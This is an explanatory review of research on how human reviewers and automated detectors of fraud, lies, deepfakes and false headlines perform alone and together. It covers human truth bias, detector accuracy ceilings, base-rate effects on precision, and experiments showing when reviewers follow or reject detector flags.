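# Human review of automated fraud and disinformation flags: when detectors help people judge, and when they mislead them

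## What do people and detectors each get wrong about deception?

Automated deception detection uses software to estimate whether a claim, statement, payment, article or video is deceptive. Insurers, banks, benefit offices, newsrooms and online platforms run these programs, called detectors, on more cases than their staff could read. A human reviewer often makes the final decision on the cases a detector flags. Psychologists have measured how well people recognise lies since the 1940s, and computer scientists have spent about 25 years building programs for the same task. There is much less research on reviewers and detectors working on the same case.

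*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a driver's statement about a car accident. The driver writes that they stopped at a red light and began to turn when it went green, and that a car from the side road then ran its own red light, hit them at the rear and sped away. The driver had a possible motive to lie, because exaggerating the damage would bring more money from the insurer. The lies in the paper's collection are embedded lies, which means false details inside a partly true account, so a dishonest driver may well have had an accident.

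Suppose an insurer receives this claim. Its detector analyses the text, perhaps with the sum claimed and the driver's earlier claims, and estimates an 82% chance that the claim is deceptive. This score is above the insurer's chosen threshold of, say, 70%, so the system flags the claim and sends it to a reviewer instead of straight to payment. The reviewer reads the statement, may ask for photographs or ring the shopping centre about its cameras, and then pays, refuses or investigates further.

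The score estimates whether a claim is deceptive, and the threshold for flagging it is a policy choice. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also produces more false alarms, which are honest claims that get flagged. A higher one produces fewer false alarms but more misses, which are deceptive claims that don't get flagged. When the flag appears, nobody at the insurer knows whether this driver lied.

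### How well people recognise lies

People are bad at detecting lies when they have only the statement to go on. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, in real time and without training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, since nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. The judges recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

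People's average accuracy at detecting lies varies little between experiments. Across 292 groups of judges, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven got above 60%. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high result to chance, because the extreme averages came from groups that made few judgements. The medium matters a little. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who had both picture and sound.

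Experience with liars does not help much either. Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy between professionals and other people in 19 studies where both groups judged the same messages. The professionals included police officers, judges, customs officials and auditors, some of whom do work close to that of a fraud reviewer. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006), which drew on 108 studies, also found that detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students. It found no significant relation between accuracy and a person's confidence, age, education or experience.

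*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) considers two explanations for why practice helps so little. One is that people hold a false stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and looks away. The other is that behaviour offers few clues to lying, and the evidence for this is strong. Researchers have tested 158 possible cues, and most had no connection with lying and the rest only a weak one. Poor feedback makes things worse, since an adjuster who pays a false claim seldom finds out. Honest claimants can also be misjudged, because in the evidence that Bond and DePaulo collected, people with a strong reason to want to be believed tend to look deceptive on video whether or not they are lying.

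The gap between 61% and 47% comes from truth bias, people's tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. The judges called about 56% of the messages true, although only half were. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, believing others is a sensible starting point because most of what people hear is honest. People become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a third-party warning like a detector's flag.

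Truth bias therefore does little harm when lies are rare but much more when they are common. Bond and DePaulo estimated that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% if almost everybody did. They found that groups that caught more lies also disbelieved more truths, and that groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were. Professionals, for example, called fewer messages true but were no better at telling lies from truths. In the insurer's terms, they had moved the threshold without improving the score.

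### What detectors achieve

Software does better than people on written or transcribed statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 text classifiers and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of lies and truths. Software keeps some of its advantage when it judges the same material as people. In an earlier comparison on interview transcripts, machine-learning models reached 69% to 77% accuracy, lay judges 55% and experts 59%.

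Progress has been slow, however. Trained people who score transcripts by hand with structured methods, such as counting details, reach about 70% accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues put the ceiling for all word-based approaches at 70–75%. Transformer models, the neural networks behind most current language software, scored 3.5 percentage points higher than older statistical methods when developers trained them for the task. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, scored 1.2 points lower than the older methods.

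Detectors are probably less accurate than even 74% in daily use. Only about 24% of the classifiers in the review were tested on data from a separate source, and their accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average. In some earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance, for example when researchers trained a model on deceptive opinions and then applied it to deceptive statements about intentions. Cues that work in one language may also fail in another.

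A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples it is trained on, which may have nothing to do with lying. A quarter of the reports in the review used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A program can score well by picking up differences between these two groups of writers, but that won't help it judge an insurance claim. The labels are often doubtful too. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could check in full, and some relied on human raters to decide which statements were lies, so the raters' errors end up in the training data.

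Detectors of machine-written text, which look for a different kind of deception, fail to transfer in a similar way. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers in one collection of texts, and found that changing the type of text lowered scores more than changing the model that wrote it. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.976 to 0.993 on the familiar collection, even when the text came from language models absent from its training. Another fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second collection. A third scored 0.910 to 0.968 there, so the failure is common but not inevitable.

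Adding faces and voices has not produced a better detector of lies. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that take in video with sound on three public collections, one from a game show and two from laboratories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right on 62%, 53% and 52% of the clips. The paper's own model, trained to describe evidence such as gaze shifts and vocal tremor before answering, reached 70%, 61% and 61%. When it was trained on two collections and tested on the third, its accuracy averaged 57%. That is only a few points above an unaided person, and none of the clips came from real insurance claims.

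The bias of general-purpose language models can also shift with the setting. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged recordings of people. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, reports that in one of these studies the model was right on 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its accuracy on lies is misleading by itself because the model called most people liars. With equal numbers of lies and truths, it would be right about 53% of the time.

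The same model leaned the other way when people talked about their friends, calling 71.7% of the statements true. Its accuracy there was 57.7%, its best result. Its worst came from interviews on which people usually score above 70%. When the interviewees included a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. Most people in such a group are honest, so a model that suspects nearly everyone is usually wrong.

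Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash still struggle to detect deception. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements of 700 written statements from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found an average accuracy of 54.6%. They also tested whether giving the models passages from the literature on seven theories of deception would help. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without, but the choice of theory strongly affected how often the models called statements true. Under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check, the models called 32% of the statements true, compared with 88% under truth-default theory.

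According to Levine's theory, the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, but the models in these tests see only a transcript and have neither. The results help us predict how a general chatbot would do if an office asked it whether a claimant's story sounds true. We can learn little from them about fraud detectors that work from payment records or claim histories.

### Why most flags can be wrong

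Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims. The reviewer receives 585 flags, 90 of them correct and 495 false, so the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 15%. The detector misses the other 10 frauds.

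In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, there are so many honest claims that the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If fraud made up 10% of claims, the same detector would have a precision of 67%. If the base rate stayed at 1% but the insurer cut false alarms to 1% of honest claims and still caught 90 frauds, precision would rise to 48%. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more of the frauds.

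A detector with these rates is far better than those in the research above. The table applies the laboratory rates to the same 10,000 claims. The calculation assumes that the text classifiers are equally accurate on lies and truths. It also makes the generous assumption that people and detectors perform as well on claims as they did on test material.

| Who or what screens the claims | Frauds caught, of 100 | Honest claims flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
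|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's detector in the example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| A text classifier at the pooled 74.4% | 74 | 2,534 | 3% |
| An unaided person | 47 | 3,861 | 1% |
| The language model with 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths | 86 | 7,970 | 1% |

The language model catches nearly as many frauds as the insurer's detector, but it would flag eight out of ten claimants as suspicious.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector in the example is right on about 95% of the claims, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. Loconte and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled results. Where nine in ten statements belonged to one class, the classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% a program would get by always naming the larger class.

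Scores can mislead in the same way. A detector is calibrated if its scores match reality, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% are deceptive. But this holds only for a particular base rate. If developers calibrate a detector on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims, a score of 70% means the odds of fraud are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of fraud before anyone sees the score are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.024 to 1, so the same claim should now score about 2%. A reviewer who sees "70%" on the screen has no way of knowing that.

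### Reviewer and detector together

The example also illustrates two terms researchers use for reviewers' mistakes. Over-reliance is following the detector when it is wrong, as when the reviewer refuses one of the 495 honest claims because it was flagged. Under-reliance is rejecting the detector when it is right, as when the reviewer dismisses the flag on one of the 90 frauds. About 85% of the flags should be cleared, so clearing most of them is under-reliance only if the cleared claims include frauds.

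Some of these errors come from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. A reviewer may act on a wrong flag, or overlook one of the ten missed frauds because the detector didn't flag it. The second error is harder to notice because an unflagged claim looks like one that somebody has already checked.

Ideally, a person and a detector together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Suppose the reviewer clears 450 of the 495 false alarms and upholds 80 of the 90 correct flags. Together they make 65 errors (20 missed frauds and 45 wrongful refusals), compared with 505 for the detector alone. Paying every claim would result in only 100 errors, so an insurer that treats all errors alike would do better with no screening than with a team that makes more than 100 errors. An insurer that cares more about missed fraud than about wrongful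 refusals, or the reverse, may rank these options differently.

Organisations can combine detectors and reviewers in several ways. In an advice workflow, the reviewer sees the detector's output before deciding, as with the shopping-centre claim. Under triage, the organisation settles some cases automatically and sends the rest to a person. The insurer already does some of this by using a threshold, which lets it pay 9,415 claims without review. With independent judgements, the reviewer assesses the claim without seeing the detector's output, and a rule or a second person then combines the two assessments.

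People recognise lies so poorly that it is fair to ask why they should be involved at all. Loconte and colleagues point out that critics judge algorithms harshly while treating human judgement as the natural alternative, despite decades of evidence on its limits. In some experiments, human involvement has made the results less accurate than those of the detector alone.

One reason to keep a human reviewer is the harm a false accusation can do. Calling a statement a lie accuses its author of lying, and a wrongful refusal may leave an honest driver with a wrecked car and a mark on their record. A detector's threshold sets the same balance between missed fraud and false accusations for all claimants, whereas a reviewer can ask for more proof where an error would do more harm. Another reason is accountability, since a claimant can demand an explanation from a reviewer, and an employer can hold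 the reviewer accountable for it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues note strong disapproval of leaving such decisions to machines, especially in legal settings.

Human reviewers can improve accuracy most directly by finding evidence outside the detector's data. Bond and DePaulo observe that people describing how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They describe physical evidence or third parties, and a process that took days, weeks or months. A reviewer who phones the shopping centre is likewise looking for evidence beyond the detector's fixed set of inputs.

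A reviewer's value therefore depends heavily on what the job allows. Suppose a reviewer can only reread the statements in the 585 flagged claims, and correctly judges 47% of lies and 61% of truths, as people did in the laboratory. That reviewer would uphold about 42 of the 90 correct flags and 193 of the 495 false alarms, so more than four in five refused claims would be honest. Precision would rise from 15% to 18%, but the reviewer would clear more than half the frauds the detector had caught.

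## Does showing a flag make a reviewer more accurate?

On average, people who see a program's output make better decisions than people working alone, but worse decisions than the better of the person or the program working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found both results by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the software advised a person.

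The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with software did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. They did worse than the better of people alone and software alone by 0.23, a small effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over the person "augmentation" and a gain over both the person and the software "synergy", another name for complementarity.

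The same results can therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on the comparison. In one of the pooled experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the software managed 73%, and people who saw its output reached 69%. People who saw the output were 14 points more accurate than people working alone, but four points less accurate than the software alone.

Reports also mix up the two comparisons because most experiments make only one of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other nine in ten can be used to test whether people do better with AI, but not whether they improve on what the AI does alone. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people working with AI did worse than the better of the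 human or the AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, but the pattern matches their earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

The right comparison depends on what the office could do instead. If the law requires a person to decide, the office needs to know whether the flag makes that person more accurate. If the office could act on the detector's output directly, it also needs to know whether a reviewer makes the decisions more or less accurate than the detector alone.

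### Why a good detector is hard to improve on

The losses in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where the software was better than the people, and on those the combination did worse than the software alone by 0.54. On tasks where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own view.

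Some arithmetic shows how much this skill matters. Suppose a detector's verdict of "truthful" or "deceptive" is right with probability *d*. The reviewer overturns a share *r* of its right verdicts and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Overturning a wrong verdict makes it right, so:

accuracy of the pair = *d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*w*

Reviewers who see a detector's verdicts are more accurate than the detector alone only if *w*/*r* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the detector's accuracy and *w* and *r* are the rates at which reviewers overturn its wrong and right verdicts. If the detector is right 69% of the time, reviewers must overturn wrong verdicts at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they overturn right ones. If it is right 89% of the time, they must do so at more than eight times the rate.

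Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people could do this with lies. They collected 1,640 written answers about the most important thing the writer planned to do in the coming week. Honest writers described their own plans, while liars described someone else's activity. A classifier trained on counts of different kinds of words in 80% of the answers was right on 69% of the rest.

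It was reasonable to expect people to help, because a person may notice factual mistakes that a program that counts words will not detect. For example, a traveller might write that they will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, where it does not run.

The 586 judges each rated five answers on a slider that ran from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. One group saw no classifier verdict, and their slider started at the midpoint. A second group's slider started at the classifier's score, and they could move it anywhere. A third group's slider also started at the classifier's score, but they could move it only ten points either way. Everyone earned a fixed fee plus 25p for each correct judgement.

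Seeing the classifier's score made almost no difference. Judges who saw it and could overrule it freely were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for judges without it. They caught 25% of the lies and believed 76% of the truths, compared with 24% and 78% without the score. The classifier itself caught 76% of the lies and cleared 60% of the truths.

The judges who could overrule the classifier showed no sign of knowing when it was wrong, overturning 54% of its wrong verdicts and 53% of its right ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second was about 1, far below the 2.2 they needed.

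The group with the ten-point limit reached 67% accuracy, so the limit prevented most of the loss of accuracy, but the judges still did not improve on the classifier. They overturned 13% of the right verdicts and 23% of the wrong ones, which made them 1.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. This difference may owe little to their judgement, because they could reverse a verdict only if the classifier's score was close to the cut-off, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. On the 180 answers that the classifier scored between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for judges with the limit and 55% for those without it.

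Some features of the task may have made people change the AI's judgement more than they would at work. Judges were instructed to adjust it by moving the slider, so leaving it alone may have felt like not doing the job. They also weren't told how accurate the classifier was, so they had little reason to defer to it.

### Confident accusations

Loconte and colleagues gave people that missing information in their experiment with the driver's statement about the car accident. They told some of their 373 participants that the detector was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate. The detector did not exist. The researchers wrote its verdicts, made the stated share of them correct, and gave each a random confidence level. Participants judged ten statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines on a slider, below another slider that showed the detector's verdict and confidence.

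People followed the better detector more closely, but they still performed worse than it did alone. The researchers measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), which here reflects how reliably the ratings placed truths above lies. The better detector scored 0.90 alone, and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the weaker detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

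News coverage, including *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), reported these figures as detection rates of 76% and 90%. The detector's AUC does match its accuracy, because its confidence was random, but an AUC of 0.76 doesn't mean that people judged 76% of the statements correctly. The experiment had no group that worked without a detector, so it can show that people did worse than a good detector but not how much the detector helped them.

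The paper's best-known result is that people resisted the detector's accusations, especially confident ones. On a 100-point scale, people who saw a verdict of "deceptive" rated the statement on average 19 points more truthful than the detector had. Those who saw a verdict of "truthful" rated it only 5 points more deceptive than the detector had. Both gaps grew as the detector's stated confidence rose.

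However, the gap between two ratings is an awkward measure of resistance. A participant who ignores the detector and rates every statement 60, or slightly truthful, is 15 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a confident one at 5. They appear to resist confident accusations most, even though the verdicts had no effect on them. Someone who averages their own view with the detector's shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

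Participants clearly used the verdicts, since they did much better with the good detector than with the bad one. The experiment also shows that they reversed correct verdicts. If everyone had only pulled the scores towards the middle in the same way, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would not have fallen. The evidence that the detector's confidence itself puts people off is weaker, because nobody recorded what participants would have said without the detector.

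Research on other kinds of advice points the other way. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that low-confidence recommendations led users to reject accurate AI suggestions, and that users thought the system more useful when its confidence was high.

### Asking for a verdict and being given one

In most fraud offices, reviewers see the flag whether or not they want it, whereas people choose whether to consult chatbots and browser tools. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) compared these two situations in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*.

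A language model trained on true and false descriptions of people's weekend plans was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but calling 47% of the truths lies. Then 2,040 people judged one statement each. They earned 50p for a correct answer and knew that half of the statements were lies and that calling a statement a lie could cost its author a bonus.

The researchers divided the judges at random into four groups of 510. One group worked alone and another always saw the algorithm's verdict. The other two could ask for the verdict for 5p, but only one of them received it. In the remaining group, people who asked learned that the verdict was unavailable and got their money back. The published rates give these counts:

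| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught, of 255 | Truths called lies, of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 46% | 40 | 58 |
| People who always saw the verdict | 56% | 94 | 61 |
| People who could buy the verdict | 51% | 83 | 79 |
| People whose requests the researchers refused | 48% | 55 | 63 |
| The algorithm alone | 67% | 206 | 120 |

Of these experiments on lies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a flag can help. People who always saw the algorithm's verdict caught more than twice as many lies as people judging alone, with almost no increase in false accusations. They were still much less accurate than the algorithm. To match it, they would have had to overturn its wrong verdicts at twice the rate of its right ones, but they overturned 49% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.2.

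Only about a third of the people who could ask for the algorithm's verdict did, but they usually followed it. When it called a statement a lie, 85% of them made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who saw the verdict without asking.

Seeing the verdict accounts for most of the rise in accusations. People who asked for the verdict and received it called 58% of the statements lies. In the group whose requests the researchers refused, people who asked called 28% of the statements lies, compared with 21% for those who did not ask. This difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but people who ask may also be slightly more suspicious to begin with.

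Von Schenk and colleagues suspect that people who would not have asked for the algorithm's verdict ignore it when they are shown it. Their data fit this idea well. If 31% of judges behave like those who asked, and the rest accuse about 20% of the time whatever the verdict, then 40% of judges should accuse after a verdict of "lie" and 15% after a verdict of "truth". The actual figures for people who always saw the verdict were 40% and 13%.

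If that is right, the average combines two kinds of reviewer, one who nearly always follows the flag and one who hardly looks at it. An office could then get quite different decisions on the same claim depending on who reviewed it. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked the people who always saw the verdict whether they would have wanted it. Paying 5p for the verdict may also make people more inclined to use it, and the authors note that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less.

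People may also ask for help mainly when they feel unsure. In *User experiences with an unobtrusive decision aid for deception detection*, novices most often used the aid when they doubted their own judgement, and they would have done better if they had followed more of its recommendations.

### Why people reject correct accusations

In all three experiments, people often rejected a detector's verdict when it was right, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. The most obvious explanation is truth bias, the tendency to believe what others say. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, judges working alone called only 19% of the statements lies, although they knew that half were.

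However, truth bias makes it easy to misread how people respond to flags. People judging without the algorithm called 81% of the statements true. People who always saw its verdict agreed with 87% of the "truth" verdicts and only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. That gap doesn't show strong resistance to accusations, because most of the agreement with "truth" verdicts would have happened anyway. Assuming that people without the algorithm accused equally often whichever verdict it would have given, a "truth" verdict lowered accusations by about 6 percentage points and a "lie" verdict raised them by about 21. The "lie" verdicts had the larger effect, but accusations also had more room to rise than to fall.

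Truth bias also can't explain everything Loconte and colleagues saw. Their participants became more suspicious of statements that the detector confidently called truthful, whereas a preference for believing people would have led them to agree with the detector.

The social consequences of calling someone a liar are harder to test, because none of the three experiments varied them. Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues did not learn of any consequences for the people they judged, but still rejected accusations. This suggests that the effect doesn't require actual harm to the accused, though the habit of not accusing people may carry over into a hypothetical task.

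A detector could also make it easier to accuse someone by giving the accuser something else to blame. Nils Köbis, the senior author of the study with four groups, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* that AI could become "an excuse for people to conveniently hide behind". If so, people who feel guilty about false accusations should be the most likely to ask for its verdict. In the experiment, guilt had no measurable link with asking, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the study measured guilt with a single question at the end.

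The evidence for overconfidence is better, but the effects are modest. Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues rated themselves against the detector on a scale from 1 (the detector is better) to 10 (I am better). Even people with the 89% detector gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Those who rated themselves higher departed further from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34, or about 12% of the variation. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so disagreeing with the detector may have raised their opinion of themselves instead of the other way round.

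Von Schenk and colleagues similarly found that people who rated the algorithm higher relative to themselves were more likely to pay for its verdict, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that participants did not know the algorithm was right 67% of the time, although Neuroscience News reports that they knew it did better than people. An experiment could test overconfidence directly by telling some participants how badly people usually detect lies, but none of the three did.

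Reviewers may also want to feel that they have contributed. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives this as the most important reason people worsen the results of good systems, and describes the same losses in baggage screening and face matching. An experiment in Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011), *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, offers some support. Users who were asked for their own observations of the speaker accepted more of the aid's recommendations but did not become more accurate. Making people feel involved may therefore lead them to agree with the aid more often without improving their decisions.

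Timing is another possible cause, since in all three experiments people saw the verdict before giving their own answer.

### What the experiments can say about professionals

The participants in these experiments were not fraud investigators, who might benefit more or less from a flag. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people recruited from crowdwork websites benefited less from AI than others did, although their 2024 analysis had found no clear difference between types of participant. Judges in two of the three experiments earned more for correct answers, and only Loconte and colleagues paid a flat fee, so lack of pay for accuracy is not the problem.

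The few experiments with professionals show similar resistance but some benefit. In *Technology dominance in complex decision making* (2010), Jensen, Lowry and colleagues gave students and law-enforcement officers a computer aid for judging recorded interviews in which the speakers had a lot at stake. Both groups became more accurate with it. Officers relied on the aid less than students did, and when it contradicted them they often did not open its explanation.

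Professionals also have a reputation to defend. Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013), in *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, tested 178 experts, 134 from the American Polygraph Association and 44 from the European border agency Frontex. A detection system contradicted each expert's judgement straight away. Some experts had first done an exercise that affirmed their worth in an unrelated area, a technique psychologists use to make people less defensive. This group viewed the system more objectively but was no more accurate, so defensiveness cannot be the only obstacle to accuracy.

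Laboratory tasks also leave out most of what gives a fraud reviewer an advantage. Participants in the three experiments could not ring a witness, check a repair bill or look at earlier claims, and they never had to justify a refusal to an angry customer. Kleinberg and Verschuere note that their judges often could not tell whether a plan was plausible, because every writer described a different one. No participant judged more than ten statements, which left little chance to learn where a detector tends to fail.

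The experiments used roughly equal numbers of lies and truths, but when fraud is rare, people can look more accurate than the classifier. Suppose the judges and classifier from Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment screened 10,000 insurance claims, 100 of them fraudulent. The classifier would miss 24 frauds and flag 3,960 honest claims, for 3,984 errors. People free to overrule it would miss 75 frauds and flag 2,376 honest claims, for 2,451 errors. People would make fewer errors only because they flag fewer claims. An office that judged its reviewers by total errors would not notice that they flag 25% of the fraudulent claims and 24% of the honest ones, which is hardly better than picking claims at random.

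Research on courts shows how hard it is to compare lay participants with professionals. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, reports that participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice, while judges in another study followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Some of those judges may have already reached the same decision, so the figures don't show that judges defer more. The review also cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, which suggests that an average can hide reviewers who are right to disagree.

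Lay participants who judge lies tend to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, but professionals may be more willing to accept harsh verdicts. In research described in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers corrected overly lenient grades about equally often whether or not the grades carried an AI label. But they were much less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI, and they took the machine's strictness as a sign of competence.

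## When do reviewers follow a detector that is wrong?

In the experiments on lies, people often rejected a detector that was right. In other settings, people, including experienced professionals, give up a correct judgement because a program contradicts it. Researchers call this a commission error. The other error of automation bias is an omission error, which means overlooking what the program didn't flag. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit the distinction to Mosier and colleagues, who also named automation bias.

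Commission errors are easier to study than omission errors, because a researcher can show people a wrong verdict and see whether they change their minds. To study omissions, the researcher also has to find out what people would have noticed without the detector.

### Acting on wrong output

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) measured how a detector can help or harm people's judgment. Participants watched short videos and said how sure they were that each was real or a deepfake, a video in which software has altered someone's face. They then saw a detector's estimate and could revise their answer. Half the videos were fake, and all came from a contest held in 2019 and 2020 that the detector had won.

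The 304 paid participants were right 66% of the time before they saw the detector's estimate and 73% afterwards. The detector alone was right on 80% of these videos, so its estimate helped individuals, but they still did worse than the detector, as in the experiments on lies. Only the average of many people's revised answers beat the detector.

The gain came from the 40 videos the detector got right, where people became about 10% more accurate. On the other 10 videos, where its estimate was wrong or undecided, they became about 3% less accurate. This average loss is small partly because it includes estimates close to 50%, which gave people little reason to change their minds.

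Confident mistakes did much more damage. The researchers also showed people fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin from outside the contest. The detector put the chance that they were fake at 2% for Kim and 8% for Putin. After people saw these estimates, the share who recognised the video as fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin. Groh and colleagues suspect that the detector failed because its training data contained swapped faces but not altered lip movements. Viewers could consider whether Kim speaks English, or whether a leader would say such a thing, but many still abandoned their correct answer.

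If a correct estimate adds about 10 points to people's accuracy and a confidently wrong one takes away about 18, the detector has to be right on roughly 64% of videos before people gain on balance. The contest winner was right on 65% of all 4,000 contest videos. Many of its mistakes there were probably less confident than the two above, so people would still have gained something, but far less than on the 50 videos in the experiment.

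DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied the same problem with political news. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 headlines, half of them true, was likely to be true. The model labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure.

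In March 2023 the researchers showed the headlines to a sample of Americans, some of whom always saw the model's assessment while others saw only the headline. People who saw the assessments were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines that the model had labeled false, and 9.12 points more likely to believe the two false headlines for which its assessment was uncertain. The assessments did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although the model had identified 90% of the false headlines.

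Fact-checks written by a person worked much better. They widened the gap between the share of true headlines that people believed and the share of false ones by 18 points. But the comparison favours the human checks, because they were all correct, gave a definite answer and commented on the publisher's reputation. An automated check with those qualities might have worked as well.

Both detectors are old. DeVerna calls the version of ChatGPT "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, and the deepfake contest ended in 2020. The experiments therefore show how people respond when a detector errs, but not how often current detectors err. Better detectors will make fewer mistakes, but each mistake may persuade more people. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, participants followed a detector more closely when they believed it was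 accurate.

### Overlooking what has no flag

People believed headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them, which shows that they can draw conclusions from a missing verdict. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true. Someone who noticed this pattern would have had good reason to believe the "unsure" headlines, but would still have been wrong about two of them.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) describes a similar problem. When fact-checkers attach warnings to some false headlines, readers may assume that the headlines without a warning have passed a check, and so believe them more than they would without any warnings. The effect appeared in online experiments both when people judged whether headlines were accurate and when they chose which ones to share. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because a headline with no label then looked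 unchecked.

This reasoning is sensible. A missing flag is good evidence that an item is legitimate if a capable detector has screened everything. In the earlier insurance example, 1% of all claims were fraudulent, but only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims were, or about 0.1%, so a reviewer is right to worry less about an unflagged claim.

People can be misled by a missing flag when they overestimate how much has been screened. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers have time to mark only 10 of the false ones. Of the 90 unmarked headlines, 40 are false, or 44%. A reader who assumes that the fact-checkers catch 40 of the 50 false headlines would expect only 10 of the remaining 60 to be false, or 17%. The same mistake can happen in a fraud office when criminals invent a scheme that is new to the detector. A missing flag is then no evidence that a claim is free of that scheme,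 but the claim looks as safe as any other unflagged claim.

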